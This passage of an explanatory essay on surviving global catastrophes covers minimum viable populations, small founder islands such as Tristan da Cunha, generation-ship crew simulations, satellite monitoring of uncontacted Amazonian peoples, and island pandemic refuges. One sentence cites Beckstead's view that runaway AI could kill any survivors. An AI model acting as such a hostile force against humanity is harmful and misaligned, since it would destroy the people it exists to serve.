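Remote people are also often less protected against old diseases. Tejedor-Garavito and colleagues estimate that Myanmar had about 230,000 infants unvaccinated against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough in districts where at least half of infants were unvaccinated and the average walk to a clinic took at least three hours. Somalia had about 200,000 such infants. Vaccination was just as low in some other districts with clinics nearby, so distance is only part of the reason.

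Very few of the people in the table would be hard to find. A village far from any road has neighbours, traders and usually officials who know where it is. A village may be missing from a population map because the model assigned its people to another place, but a visitor could still walk there. Only the submariners and some of the uncontacted peoples are hidden. Even counting all the uncontacted peoples, these groups total about 9,500 to 26,000 people.

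## How small a group can survive and grow

Survivors of a catastrophe can have food and safety and still be too few to last. In conservation biology, the minimum viable population is the smallest group that has a chosen chance of lasting for a chosen time. The ecologist Mark Shaffer, who introduced the idea in 1981, used a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Later researchers more often used 95% over 50 to 100 years, according to *Minimum viable populations* (Flather, Hayward and colleagues, 2011). A group can easily meet this later standard without meeting Shaffer's.

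### Chance and inbreeding

Chance matters more in small groups because a few events can decide whether the group survives. If a group has ten babies, there is about a 1 in 18 chance that two or fewer are girls. If it has a hundred babies, the chance that 20 or fewer are girls is less than one in a billion.

A single accident can also kill several adults. In November 1885, 15 men from Tristan da Cunha drowned when they rowed out to meet a passing ship, leaving only a handful of adult men on the island. Many widows later left with their children, and the population fell from about 106 to 59 by 1891.

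Inbreeding harms a small group gradually. Most people carry some harmful gene variants that do little damage as long as the copy of the gene from the other parent works. Relatives often carry the same variants, so their children are more likely to inherit two faulty copies. In a small closed group, everyone becomes related within a few generations, however carefully people choose partners.

*The genetic status and rescue measure for a geographically isolated population* simulates a small group of Amur tigers with and without harm from inbreeding. Without it, the group had an 86.5% chance of surviving for a century. With a fairly typical level of harm, the chance was 2%, even though the group grew for the first 11 years. Growth soon after a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that a human group was safe.

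### Head count and effective size

The rate of inbreeding depends on how many people have children, and how evenly, more than on how many people there are. Geneticists therefore use the effective population size, *Ne*, which is the size of an idealised group that would become inbred at the same rate. In that idealised group, everyone has the same chance of being a parent. For a group with unequal numbers of men and women,

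*Ne* = 4 × women × men / (women + men)

A crew of 100 with 10 women has an effective size of only 4 × 10 × 90 / 100 = 36, because half of every child's genes come from one of the ten mothers. Adding men hardly helps, because the effective size with ten women can never exceed 40. If each woman had children with only one man, 80 of the men would have none, and the effective size would fall to 20.

The share of genetic variation left after *t* generations is (1 − 1/(2*Ne*))^*t*. A population with an effective size of 36 loses 1.4% of its variation in one generation and nearly 7% in five, so a single generation at that size does little damage. Too few births would be a more immediate problem for the crew of 100. If each woman raised four children to adulthood, the next generation would have 40 people, and the population would fall by more than half once the original crew died. But about 20 of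 those 40 would be women, and if they and later generations of women also raised four children each, the group would double every generation.

### The 50/500 rule

In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed that a population needs an effective size of at least 50 in the short term and 500 in the long term. Jamieson and Allendorf (2012) explain where the numbers come from in *How does the 50/500 rule apply to MVPs?* Animal breeders had found that they could not keep their stock healthy when inbreeding rose by 2 to 3% per generation. Franklin cautiously set the limit at 1%, which is the rate at an effective size of 50, or 1/(2 × 50). The 500 is the size at which new mutations should replace the variation a population loses by chance, so that it can still adapt to new conditions. He based it partly on the mutation rate for the number of bristles on a fruit fly's abdomen.

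Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, proposed doubling both numbers, to at least 100 and 1,000. Housefly populations with an effective size of about 90 had suffered from inbreeding within five generations. For wild animals, they used an average in which fitness (survival and reproduction combined) falls to about e^(−6*F*) of its level without inbreeding, where *F* is the level of inbreeding. Five generations at an effective size of 50 raise *F* to about 5% and cut fitness by 26%.

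They considered a 10% loss tolerable. They calculated that staying within that limit requires an effective size of 142, but recommended 100 because the data were limited and natural selection might remove some harmful variants, a process called purging. *Characterizing and Eliminating the Inbreeding Load*, a review, concludes that purging should work in populations of a few tens or more but may fail in smaller ones.

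These are effective sizes, and head counts are usually much larger. Frankham and colleagues put the average ratio of effective size to head count in wild species at 0.1 to 0.2, so an effective size of 100 would need 500 to 1,000 adults, and 1,000 would need 5,000 to 10,000. Turchin and Green overlook this when they suggest an island population of 100 to 1,000. They also cite Frankham and colleagues for minimum sizes of 50 and 500, which Frankham and colleagues consider too low.

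Conservation biologists also dispute whether any fixed number can work for every species. One group had recommended a minimum of 5,000 adults for all species. Flather and colleagues re-examined estimates for 102 vertebrate species and found that plausible values ran from 425 to 54,712. For 61 of them, the plausible range did not include 5,000. In *Minimum viable population size* (2011), defenders of the threshold conceded that species vary substantially, but thought it imprudent to ignore minimum sizes altogether.

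Jamieson and Allendorf object to treating 500 as a line below which a population is heading for extinction. They describe the South Island saddleback, a New Zealand bird that rats nearly wiped out. Conservationists moved the last 36 birds to two islands without rats, and more than 2,000 now live on islands around the South Island. The birds have little genetic variation, which could make new diseases more dangerous to them, but their recovery shows that removing the cause of a decline can matter more than how many animals are left. Frankham and colleagues agree that populations below 1,000 are not doomed in the short to medium term. Hardly any livestock breeds reach that size, according to *Modelling breeding strategies against genetic defects in a vulnerable cattle breed*, though farmers feed and protect them.

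The figure of 26% probably overstates the harm to people. A child of first cousins has an *F* of 6.25%, slightly more than five generations at an effective size of 50 would produce. The wild-animal formula predicts a 31% loss of fitness for such a child, but surveys of cousin marriages typically find about four extra deaths before adulthood per hundred children. Those surveys don't measure any later effect on fertility, and hunger and untreated illness after a catastrophe could make the harm worse, but the difference between the prediction and the surveys is large.

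### Islands with a few founders

Tristan da Cunha's civilian settlement began in 1817, when a British garrison left and a corporal, William Glass, stayed with his family and a few companions. *Cysteinyl Leukotrienes Pathway Genes, Atopic Asthma and Drug Response* refers to seven founders, while genealogies that include later arrivals list about 15, who arrived over nearly a century. Several women came from St Helena in 1827, two Italian sailors after a shipwreck in 1892, and two Irish sisters in 1908.

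Tristan da Cunha's population fell sharply twice, first when most families emigrated in the 1850s and again after the boat accident. It then grew roughly 2% a year, from 59 in 1891 to about 260 in 1961. *First quantification of subtidal community structure at Tristan da Cunha Islands* later put the population at about 270, but it has since fallen to 221.

The islanders still carry harmful genes from their founders. More than one founder had asthma, and 36% of the islanders have it, a rate that rarely exceeds 10% elsewhere. In the 1960s, four of about 240 islanders had retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys sight. These conditions caused suffering but did not stop the population growing.

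Nine mutineers from HMS *Bounty*, six Polynesian men and about a dozen Polynesian women landed on Pitcairn in 1790. The men nearly ended the settlement by killing one another. When an American ship found the island in 1808, one man was alive, with about 34 women and children. The population then grew by an average of 3.6% a year, to about 193 in 1856. Most of the early growth came from the founders, since only three outside men settled and married there in the 1820s. In 1856 the whole community moved to Norfolk Island because Pitcairn could not support them, though some families later returned.

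Outsiders contributed far more on Norfolk Island. *Legacy of mutiny on the Bounty* traces a pedigree of 5,742 people over more than 200 years and finds that 17 original founders supplied, on average, one third of present-day islanders' genes. Most of the rest must have come from people who joined later. *Variants in the human potassium channel gene (KCNN3) are associated with migraine* reports that 154 of 600 volunteers on the island (25.7%) had migraines, about twice the usual rate, though people with migraines may have been keener to take part.

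Islanders can also undercount their founders. People on Chile's Robinson Crusoe Island remembered eight founding families, but the DNA evidence in *The Genetic Population Structure of Robinson Crusoe Island, Chile* indicates 23 independent founders. If people on other islands have made similar undercounts, their accounts make tiny groups look more successful than they were.

The case for a refuge of a hundred people is weak because the founding groups it relies on were probably larger than that. Beckstead records that Matheny's figure of under 100 founders for the Americas and Polynesia came from two genetic studies. Murray-McIntosh and colleagues (1998) estimated that about 70 women founded the Māori population of New Zealand, or more than 100 people including men. A later analysis put the number of women at nearly 200. Hey's 2005 estimate of about 70 people for the Americas is an effective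 size. If effective size was 0.2 to 0.5 of the head count, the group had between 140 and 350 adults. Polynesian settlers also travelled in large canoes with crops and animals, and for a time they could sail back to their home islands.

### Settlements that disappeared

Polynesians once lived on Pitcairn and Norfolk Island, the two *Bounty* islands, but both were empty when Europeans first saw them. Nobody knows whether the last inhabitants died or sailed away.

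Henderson Island, northeast of Pitcairn, could probably never support more than a few dozen people. Its inhabitants imported stone tools from Pitcairn and pearl shell from Mangareva until around 1450, and the settlement seems to have lasted another century or more after that. They would have lost trade and marriage partners at the same time, so archaeologists cannot easily tell which loss mattered more.

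The Norse who settled Greenland around 985 disappeared in the fifteenth century, even though this farming population had numbered perhaps 2,000 or more. A colder climate, poorer trade and emigration probably all contributed. Aboriginal Tasmanians survived in isolation for much longer. Rising seas cut them off from the Australian mainland at least 8,000 years ago, and several thousand people were living on the island when the British arrived in 1803. They are the best evidence that a few thousand people can last for hundreds of generations alone, though they began with established skills and a territory the size of Ireland.

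### Simulated crews for a voyage of generations

Researchers who study interstellar travel have simulated small closed populations over much longer periods. *HERITAGE* (Marin, 2017) introduced a program that follows each member of a spaceship's crew through random births, deaths and pairings. The anthropologist John Moore had proposed a crew of about 150 young people who would have their children late. After a simulated voyage of 200 years, that crew had shrunk to about a third of its original size, and about 20% of the remaining people were inbred to some degree. Marin recommended carrying frozen sperm, eggs and embryos. Beckstead mentions a private shelter company that planned a store of sperm and eggs, but the store would be useful only while its freezers worked.

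Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, extended the voyage to 6,300 years and found that a starting crew of 98 was enough if it followed strict rules. Half the crew are women, and at departure everyone is about 20 years old and unrelated. Women have children only between the ages of 32 and 40, with no permanent couples and never with a relative. They have three children each on average until the ship holds 450 people, after which nobody may conceive until deaths make room.

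| Starting crew | Simulated voyages that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 28 | None |
| 50 | About 50%, give or take 15 points |
| 68 | 94–98% |
| 98 | All 100 |

The birth rules mattered more than the size of the crew. With a fixed average of two children per woman, a crew of 150 died out after about a tenth of the voyage, and a crew of 14,000 after about 1,300 years. Some women are infertile or die young, so an average of two children is too few to replace the population. The crew of 150 also died out when childbearing was limited to ages 35 to 40, even when the rules allowed more children.

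The program cannot have prevented all inbreeding for 6,300 years. A person with no repeated ancestors would have 128 different ones seven generations back, but there were only 98 founders. Every possible couple would share a founder within about 250 years, so the program must have excluded only closer relatives. A hundred successes in a hundred runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit because their program leaves out mutation, natural selection and the random loss of gene variants.

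Survivors on Earth would lack the ship's guaranteed food and its equal numbers of young men and women. But they would have room to grow and could accept marriages between cousins. When the simulation allowed moderate inbreeding of up to 10%, a crew of 60 completed the voyage without difficulty. When it allowed none, three of ten sample voyages failed, all within the first thousand years. A catastrophe that killed 30% of the crew in year 2500 never ended a voyage, because the population was large by then.

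### Applying the numbers to isolated groups

The table applies the sex-ratio formula to four groups. It assumes a forager band of 50 with 12 women and 12 men of childbearing age, and an island village of 221 with 35 of each. A quarter of the South Pole crew and a tenth of the submarine crew are women. The effective sizes are upper limits, because some crew members would be too old to have children and others would not want any.

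| Group | Head count | Women who could have children | Effective size at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forager band | 50 | 12 | 24 |
| Island village | 221 | 35 | 70 |
| South Pole winter crew | 45 | 11 | 33 |
| Submarine crew | 140 | 14 | 50 |

The submarine crew has twice the effective size of the forager band but a much worse chance of lasting. The band already has children and adults who know how to feed them, while the crew would start with no children and no farm. If each of the crew's 14 women raised four children, the second generation would have 56 people, about 28 of them women. The winter crew would face the same problem with fewer people, and would first have to leave Antarctica.

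The island village has the best prospects of the four, provided it can feed itself. Its people may be distant cousins, as on Tristan, and so carry less genetic variation than 70 unrelated people would, but Tristan's population recovered after falling to 59. A forager band could last for several generations alone, or die out after one bad hunting accident. Bands normally find husbands and wives in neighbouring bands, and a lone band would soon run out of partners who were not close relatives.

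Contact between groups would improve these odds considerably. Ten separate bands with an effective size of 24 would each lose about 10% of their genetic variation in five generations. If the bands intermarried freely, they would have a combined effective size of 240 and lose about 1%. Separated groups tend to keep different variants. In *Actionable genetic variants in 4,198 Scottish participants*, 95% of people with one harmful variant of the *BRCA1* gene, which raises the risk of cancer, traced their families to Westray, an island in Orkney. Another harmful variant, in *BRCA2*, came mostly from Whalsay in Shetland. Marriage between people from such islands makes a child less likely to inherit two copies of the same variant.

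Groups would not have to merge. Jamieson and Allendorf note that very little movement between populations can maintain substantial variation. After a pandemic, groups could stay apart for a generation with little genetic loss and meet once the infection had died out. A shortage of partners might force them to meet sooner, especially if a group had lost most of its women or men.

The submarine crew and the island village could help each other by forming one group of 49 women and 161 men. Its effective size would be about 150, more than twice the village's. But it would have only 40% more possible mothers than the village alone, and the village would have 140 more people to feed.

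## What satellites and aircraft can see

Nobody can take a census of peoples who avoid outsiders, so governments and researchers have used aircraft and satellites to look for signs that these populations are growing or shrinking, mostly to protect the people and their land. Other teams have mapped buildings and ships for purposes such as disaster relief and regulating fishing.

A photograph of a roof or a clearing is enough to map a place. Confirming that people live there requires seeing them or something they used recently. To locate all of them, outsiders would need a complete count that stayed correct as people moved. The published evidence is strong on where these places are, uneven on whether people live in them, and very weak on complete counts.

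### Overflights and traces on the ground

Funai, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, has flown over isolated villages near the border with Peru since at least 1998. Its staff photograph houses and gardens and estimate how many people live there. According to *Remote sensing and conservation of isolated indigenous villages in Amazonia* (Walker, Hamilton and Groth, 2014), the flights cost about US$1,500 an hour. They also frighten the villagers, who often run for cover or shoot arrows at the plane. People hiding under roofs or trees do not appear in the photographs, which makes the population estimates less accurate.

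An overflight can still settle whether a community exists. In February 2023, several Brazilian agencies flew over the Moxihatëtëa, an isolated Yanomami group that Funai had monitored since 2010. Itabira Online, a local news site, reports that aerial photographs showed communal houses and food crops near an illegal gold mine.

Where there are no villages to photograph, Funai relies on the traces that people leave. Brasil 247 (2026) reports that the government has begun physically marking out the land of the Kawahiva, another isolated people. Journalists who travelled more than 100 km through the territory in 2024 recorded bows and arrows. Such finds are good evidence of people but give only a rough idea of how many.

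The register of isolated groups also has gaps. In 2024 Funai told the news agency Agência Pública that it had no earlier record of any kind for a group reported in the state of Amazonas, according to IHU (2024), a Brazilian university's news site. If the report is right, the group had gone unrecorded even though Brazil has looked for such groups for decades.

### Villages measured by satellite

The anthropologist Robert Walker and colleagues have published the main satellite studies of isolated villages. Satellite images let researchers measure the same gardens again in later years without frightening anyone. Walker, Hamilton and Groth began with five villages, and *Geographic Distribution of Isolated Indigenous Societies in Amazonia* (Kesler and Walker, 2015) extended the work to 28. In 2016 Walker and colleagues followed eight groups, and the head counts of uncontacted peoples given earlier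 in this account come from that study. *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia* (Walker, Flinn and colleagues, 2023) returned to the two largest groups that clear gardens.

| Year | What the researchers measured | Estimated people | Conclusion about survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Five villages, one of them compared over 14 months | 510 in four villages | Three small villages could soon fall below a minimum viable population |
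| 2015 | 28 villages | About 1,740 in 27 villages | Not tested, but all 28 lay inside recognised Indigenous territories |
| 2016 | Eight groups over 10 to 14 years | About 400 in one group, under 120 in each of the others | Seven of the eight critically endangered |
| 2023 | Two groups over about two decades | 500–1,000 in one, under 100 in the other | The larger looks viable for now; the smaller shows no convincing growth |

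The researchers started from places that Funai had already reported and used the images to confirm and measure them, so the studies did not discover unknown peoples. The 2014 team could not find other villages that had been reported near one of the five in its study. The 28 villages can belong to at most 28 groups, about a quarter of the 114 records on Funai's register.

The estimates of 2015 and 2016 assume nine people per cleared hectare, an average from four villages where Funai had estimated the population. The two smallest villages had about 15 people per hectare, and one of the larger ones had fewer than six. Those rates would give a total of about 1,100 to 3,000 people on all the land that Kesler and Walker measured. If small villages are generally more crowded, the seven groups that Walker and colleagues judged critically endangered in 2016 may be more than 50% larger than estimated,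 though still small.

One of the 28 sites was the home of a man whom outsiders called Tanaru, who was the last survivor of his people and died in 2022. The lowest estimate for any site was three people, and that site was probably his. His may be the only case in which outsiders knew where every member of an isolated people was, and the standard method seems to have estimated three people when there was only one.

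Cleared land is also an uncertain guide to population growth. In the 2014 study, fields on the western side of the largest village grew from 12 to 28 hectares in 14 months, while most of the eastern fields were becoming overgrown. Funai estimated that the village's population had doubled in 20 years, but attributed the increase to refugees from other areas. Refugees would make a village larger, as births would, without increasing the total number of isolated people.

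By 2023 there was better evidence that that group was growing. It had spread into at least four clusters of houses, and the area it cleared had risen by about 17% a year since 2015, fast enough to double in under five years. That is more than four times the usual population growth of Amazonian peoples after peaceful contact, so the population cannot have grown as fast as the cleared area. Walker, Flinn and colleagues suggest that steel tools explain part of the difference, because they make felling trees easier. They think large-scale immigration is unlikely, since the other isolated groups nearby are almost certainly small.

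The 2023 researchers call this result tentative support for leaving isolated groups alone, whereas the 2016 study recommended contact with groups that were not growing. These positions differ less than they seem to, because the 2016 study had already found this group growing, and the 2023 researchers were still pessimistic about the small, solitary villages. The 2023 study recorded several more years of growth in the most successful group, which is some evidence that an isolated people can recover without outside help. The researchers could not tell whether COVID-19 had reached any uncontacted group.

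### Groups that drop out of sight

In late 2014 an isolated Yanomami group abandoned its village, and the forest grew over it. Walker and colleagues, who had followed the group for years, wrote in 2016 that they did not know where the people had gone or whether they were still alive. Overflights eventually showed them living at a new site with large gardens and a circular communal house of 17 sections, up from 16. In 2020 they moved again and built two houses with 23 sections between them.

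Another small village, in Peru, has been missing for longer. Its people cleared a little over a hectare a year until 2015 and about three hectares in 2016 and 2017. Satellites detected no further clearing over the next five years. The inhabitants, probably fewer than 50, may have died, joined another group or given up farming.

Nomads are even harder to follow. Walker, Flinn and colleagues call the Mashco Piro of Peru "nearly impossible to track with satellite imagery". Most of what outsiders know about them comes from chance encounters and riverside camps, one of which held more than 100 people in 2013. Population counts are too uncertain to establish which isolated people is the largest. Survival International names the Mashco Piro, at about 750 people, while Walker, Flinn and colleagues name the growing group in Brazil, at 500 to 1,000.

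Some isolated groups deliberately make themselves hard to see. In Agência Brasil's *The challenge of protecting the Amazon's uncontacted peoples* (2023), the anthropologist Gilberto Azanha says that "concealment means leaving little trace" and describes one group that has stopped planting crops, opening clearings and building permanent houses. Tiago Moreira, of the Instituto Socioambiental, a Brazilian research and advocacy organisation, says in the same article that it is nearly impossible to locate isolated groups by satellite. His institute instead uses the images to monitor deforestation and other threats to the groups' land.

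Satellite images can also suggest people where there are none. Walker, Hamilton and Groth noted more than 30 clearings in a Peruvian national park that looked like possible villages. An overflight showed that all were natural.

The opposite mistake, treating a lack of visible clearings as evidence that nobody lives there, can do more harm. In September 2021 a Funai team in the state of Pará found a clay drinking vessel that seemed recently used, the shell of a tortoise eaten about three months earlier, and an old garden. Two months later, officials at the agency's headquarters disputed the findings, partly because satellite images showed no clearings typical of isolated people. An investigation carried by the Brazilian news site Brasil de Fato quotes the remote-sensing specialist Juan Doblas, who said the images were too coarse to show such small gardens. A group of independent experts on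 isolated peoples added that some gardens lie under the trees and that some groups make none. A court later forced the government to keep protecting the land. The objects on the ground were far better evidence than the missing clearings, because one would expect the images to show no clearings whether the forest was empty or home to a small group.

### What building maps leave out

Most remote people are not hiding. Population maps locate them partly by using software that finds buildings in satellite images. According to *GlobalBuildingAtlas* (2025), by Zhu and colleagues, Google's map of the Global South contains 1.8 billion buildings, and Microsoft's map of the world except China contains 1.4 billion. Zhu and colleagues found that no existing map was complete, so they combined several with their own and reached 2.75 billion.

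Maps of buildings have improved greatly. *Mapping the world population one building at a time* (2017) compared three maps in one rural area. The European Union's Global Human Settlement Layer, which estimates how much of each grid square buildings cover, found 4% of the buildings there. A second map found 6%, and the paper's own new map found 84%. The gap was large enough to matter for counting rural people, though the new map's makers ran the test themselves and the European map has since changed.

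Two independent tests from 2026 are more current. *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets* (Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues, 2026) checked seven maps against buildings that people had outlined in 135 places, many of them in poorer countries. For the three maps that draw individual buildings, a mapped building counted as correct if it overlapped a real one closely enough. The table gives the results for the typical place.

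| Map | Real buildings that the map found | Mapped buildings that matched a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Overture Maps (merged from several sources) | 93% | 72% |
| GlobalBuildingAtlas | 72% | 53% |
| 3D-GloBFP (based largely on Microsoft's map) | 45% | 46% |

Some of these misses are buildings that the map shows with the wrong shape or slightly out of place. 3D-GloBFP found fewer than half the buildings by this test, but its total building area was within 5% of the true figure. Overture's score may be too high, because Overture shares volunteer-made data with some of the outlines that Balogun and colleagues used as the standard.

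The four maps that use grid squares did best where there were more than 300 buildings per square kilometre and worst where there were fewer than 20, as is usual for a hamlet in a forest. Balogun and colleagues excluded every building smaller than 20 square metres, to avoid errors in drawing, so their results do not cover the smallest huts and shelters.

*Global Building Area Estimation Products* (Lahrichi, Allabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared four maps with nearly 1.5 million buildings that analysts had marked by hand. Microsoft's newer density map, TEMPO, underestimated building area by about 7%, GlobalBuildingAtlas by about 11% and Overture by about 20%. The European layer overestimated it by 24 to 29%, and in Africa showed more than twice the true area. The other three maps were more accurate in thinly populated countryside than in dense cities, perhaps because separate farmhouses are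 easier to outline than buildings on crowded streets.

The two tests give good evidence about ordinary villages, but not about shelters under trees, which neither examined separately. The European layer's makers acknowledge uncertainty about sparse rural settlements and very small or isolated buildings, and TEMPO's makers say it can miss the same kinds of structure.

Even a perfect map of buildings would give a poor count of people. In one isolated village of about 50 people, Walker, Hamilton and Groth measured five houses with a combined floor area of 128 square metres. The contacted Indigenous villages they used for comparison had 17 square metres of building area per person, partly because those villages had schools, churches and clinics. Applying that figure to the isolated village would give an estimate of about eight people.

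### Ships without public tracks

Most large ships broadcast their position by radio to avoid collisions, and anyone can follow them on public websites. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared those broadcasts with satellite images from 2017 to 2021 and found that 72 to 76% of industrial fishing vessels and 21 to 30% of transport and energy vessels were missing from public tracking. Many of the missing fishing vessels were around Africa and South Asia.

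A vessel can be missing from public tracking without hiding, because some countries do not require fishing boats to broadcast and receivers miss some signals. These vessels were also visible in the images, so they were absent only from the public record. Earlier estimates put 340,000 to 700,000 people at sea on larger fishing vessels. If crews were untracked in the same proportion as vessels, about 250,000 to 530,000 people would be on ships that public websites do not show.

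The study is much weaker evidence about individual crews. The images covered mainly coastal waters, where most industrial activity takes place, and left out most of the open ocean, where crews are most isolated. Many boats were too small to appear. Each image shows where a ship was at one moment, but not who was aboard or where it went next. The researchers could still estimate how much activity was missing from the public record.

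### Whether the oceans will become transparent

Experts disagree about how long submarines will be able to stay hidden. Light and radio waves travel only a short way through seawater, so navies have mostly listened for submarines, and submarine builders have responded by making them quieter. Some analysts expect better sensors and computers to give searchers a lasting advantage, a prospect they call transparent oceans.

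Bradbury and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Oceans?*, a report from the Australian National University, judged that the oceans were likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s. They expected methods of detecting submarines to improve faster than methods of hiding them. By contrast, Owen Cote, a naval warfare specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that American missile submarines were very quiet and likely to stay safe. He thought that how exposed a submarine is depends on which navy built it and which navy is looking for it.

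Much of the disagreement is about how far to extrapolate from improving sensors. A method that fails to detect submarines today may work in 30 years. But people have predicted since the Cold War that submarines would no longer be able to hide in the oceans, and submarine builders have had decades to respond to each advance. A method that works in a narrow strait may also be useless across an ocean.

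Public evidence cannot settle how well submarines can hide, because navies keep their successes and failures in detection secret. In February 2009 the British missile submarine HMS *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant* collided in the Atlantic, and neither crew seems to have known that the other was there. The collision gives some indication of how well submarines could hide at the time, but it was one encounter between two boats trying not to be noticed, so it is weak evidence of what a dedicated search could find in the 2050s.

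### Who should know the locations

Researchers who monitor isolated villages have to decide how much to publish. Walker, Hamilton and Groth abbreviated the village names and, like Survival International, withheld the locations. One of the researchers told Mongabay (2015) that exact locations "might facilitate some people causing harm to these isolated villages". Kesler and Walker left the coordinates out of their paper but offered them to research organisations and government agencies that could guarantee not to pass them on or use them to make contact.

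Outsiders cannot check a result if they do not know which village it describes. Brazil and Peru also monitor isolated groups by satellite without publishing what they find, which Smithsonian Magazine's *Protecting the World's Last Isolated Communities From Above* says leaves advocates uninformed. A government that keeps this evidence secret can protect a group quietly, but it can also ignore signs that loggers have reached the group.

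The dispute in Pará shows that restricted data can still reach the wrong people. Two days before officials issued their opinion against the field team, the president of Funai met a senator who wanted to abolish the protected territory. According to Brasil de Fato, the senator saw the locations of the traces at that meeting. Fábio Nogueira, one of the independent experts, thought land-grabbers had probably then obtained them. The vetting that Kesler and Walker proposed would not have prevented this, since the leak came from the agency responsible for protecting the group.

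Monitoring isolated groups also raises ethical questions. Smithsonian Magazine acknowledged that satellite monitoring might sound "eerie and invasive", though the researchers prefer it to flights or expeditions, which cause fear and can spread disease. The people in the images cannot consent, and outsiders could use the pictures to argue for unwanted contact. But loggers and miners enter these forests with or without monitoring, and a government under pressure can more easily declare the land empty if there is no record of who lives there.

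Protecting a territory does not require publishing where in it people live. The government declared the Kawahiva territory in 2016 but did not mark its boundary on the ground for ten years, and critics said the delay helped illegal loggers and land-grabbers invade. The markers show outsiders where they may not go without revealing where the Kawahiva are within the boundary.

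## Which isolated groups survive pandemics, nuclear war and lost sunlight

An island that turned away every ship during a pandemic could still lose its harvest if soot from a nuclear war blocked the sunlight, and a submarine crew that survived the war could run out of food long before the sky cleared.

### Which catastrophes leave anyone to protect

Beckstead considered whether a purpose-built refuge could help with each of the global catastrophes earlier writers had proposed. In his account, people who build a refuge are betting that a catastrophe will happen, that those inside will survive it, and that they will then be able to help civilisation recover when people outside could not do so alone.

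Some catastrophes would be too strong for any refuge. Beckstead included physics disasters that destroy the planet, and also alien invasion and runaway AI, because such powerful hostile forces could probably kill any survivors. Other catastrophes would be too weak to make a refuge necessary. Hanson had counted earthquakes as a possible global catastrophe by extending a power law to extreme sizes. Beckstead replied that rock breaks before it can build up enough pressure for an earthquake much above magnitude 9.6. An earthquake of about that size struck Chile in 1960 and came nowhere near causing a global catastrophe.

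He also thought refuges would be of little use against lasting environmental damage, such as climate change or the effects of a nearby supernova. The occupants would presumably have to come out into the damaged world.

The case for a refuge would be strongest if only its occupants survived a catastrophe. Beckstead found just two proposed events that might fit, a pandemic engineered to kill everyone and a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radioactive cobalt. He considered the cobalt weapon implausible, since nobody is known to have built one and the radioactive material would be unlikely to spread evenly enough. An engineered pandemic would also have to reach uncontacted peoples, which he thought was possible but would take a special effort. If even a few of those peoples survived, humanity's survival would not depend on the refuge alone.

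This argument is somewhat stronger than it was in 2015, when Beckstead wrote of more than a hundred uncontacted groups, because Survival International now lists 196. But nearly all of them live in the Amazon, so their fates are less independent than if they were spread around the world.

Beckstead did not think the immediate effects of a nuclear war threatened extinction. He cited a 1979 US government report that estimated an all-out war would kill 35 to 77% of Americans and 20 to 40% of Russians within 30 days. He was more concerned about a possible food shortage afterwards. People might fight over the remaining stocks or share them so evenly that everyone starved. A refuge could never add much to the world's food supply, but a secret, well-stocked one could escape both outcomes. So could an armed group that seized a grain store, or a remote community of survivalists.

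*Nonindustrial pretreatment and enzymes can yield sufficient calories from lignocellulosic biomass* estimates that the world's food stocks would feed everyone for four to six months. They would feed a tenth of humanity for 40 to 60 months if those people could reach the food and keep it from spoiling.

Beckstead expected well over one person in 10,000 to survive a social collapse, which would be more than 800,000 people today. Many would be farmers or hunters, so a refuge's main advantage would be keeping skilled people, food and tools together.

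Beckstead was less confident that isolated peoples would ever rebuild modern industry. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has argued that advanced technology depended on particular habits concerning science and industry, and that it might never have arisen elsewhere if it had not arisen in Europe. If Mokyr is right, peoples who avoid outsiders might live for thousands of years without developing it. Beckstead added that survivors who knew Western science could also fail to rebuild industry. A people that hunted and farmed indefinitely would not be extinct, so this doubt concerns recovery more than survival.

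### Which islands could rebuild after a pandemic

The New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have worked for several years on the harder problem of recovery. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) compared 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders, using published data in nine areas covering each country's location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the others well behind. According to a University of Otago press release, the researchers set the minimum population because a larger society would be more likely to restart global civilisation.

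Their next study, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), combined 14 measures into a score from 0 to 1. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58. According to Newswise, a press-release service, Japan and Cuba came next, and the measures included education, military capability, climate vulnerability and health security. Boyd and Wilson also found that in the first months of COVID-19, the virus took longer to reach islands that had fewer visitors and were farther from other land.

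Baum and Adams (2022), in *Pandemic Refuges*, followed the ten highest-ranked islands until January 2022. By then, New Zealand had reported about one death per 100,000 people, Australia 11 and Iceland 12, while seventh-ranked Trinidad and Tobago had reported 228, close to Russia's 221. The ranking therefore identified the best performers, but a place in the top ten did not guarantee a low death rate.

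Iceland's low COVID-19 death rate is also misleading as evidence of isolation, because Iceland kept most infected people alive without keeping the virus out. Baum and Adams give modelled estimates of about 73 infections per 100 people in Iceland and 0.6 in New Zealand. Iceland's approach would not be enough against a disease that killed nearly everyone it infected. Iceland might close its border for much longer in such a pandemic, but COVID-19 does not show whether it could do so in time. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats*, a study that modelled border closure, advises even well-organised island governments to assume a fairly high chance that a closure will come too late or fail.

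The minimum population of 250,000 excludes every small community that might matter to bare survival, such as Tristan da Cunha, which has less than a thousandth of that number. Boyd and Wilson also left open whether large islands within countries, such as Tasmania or New Zealand's South Island, would make better refuges than whole states.

Baum and Adams consider refuges as large as China, which they say could sustain civilisation by itself if it came through a catastrophe more or less unharmed. They distinguish closed refuges, which admit nobody, from open ones, which keep some outside contact and contain any outbreaks that result. Open refuges can help other survivors and keep trading, but a closed one is safer if a single infection could kill the whole community.

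### Food after a nuclear war

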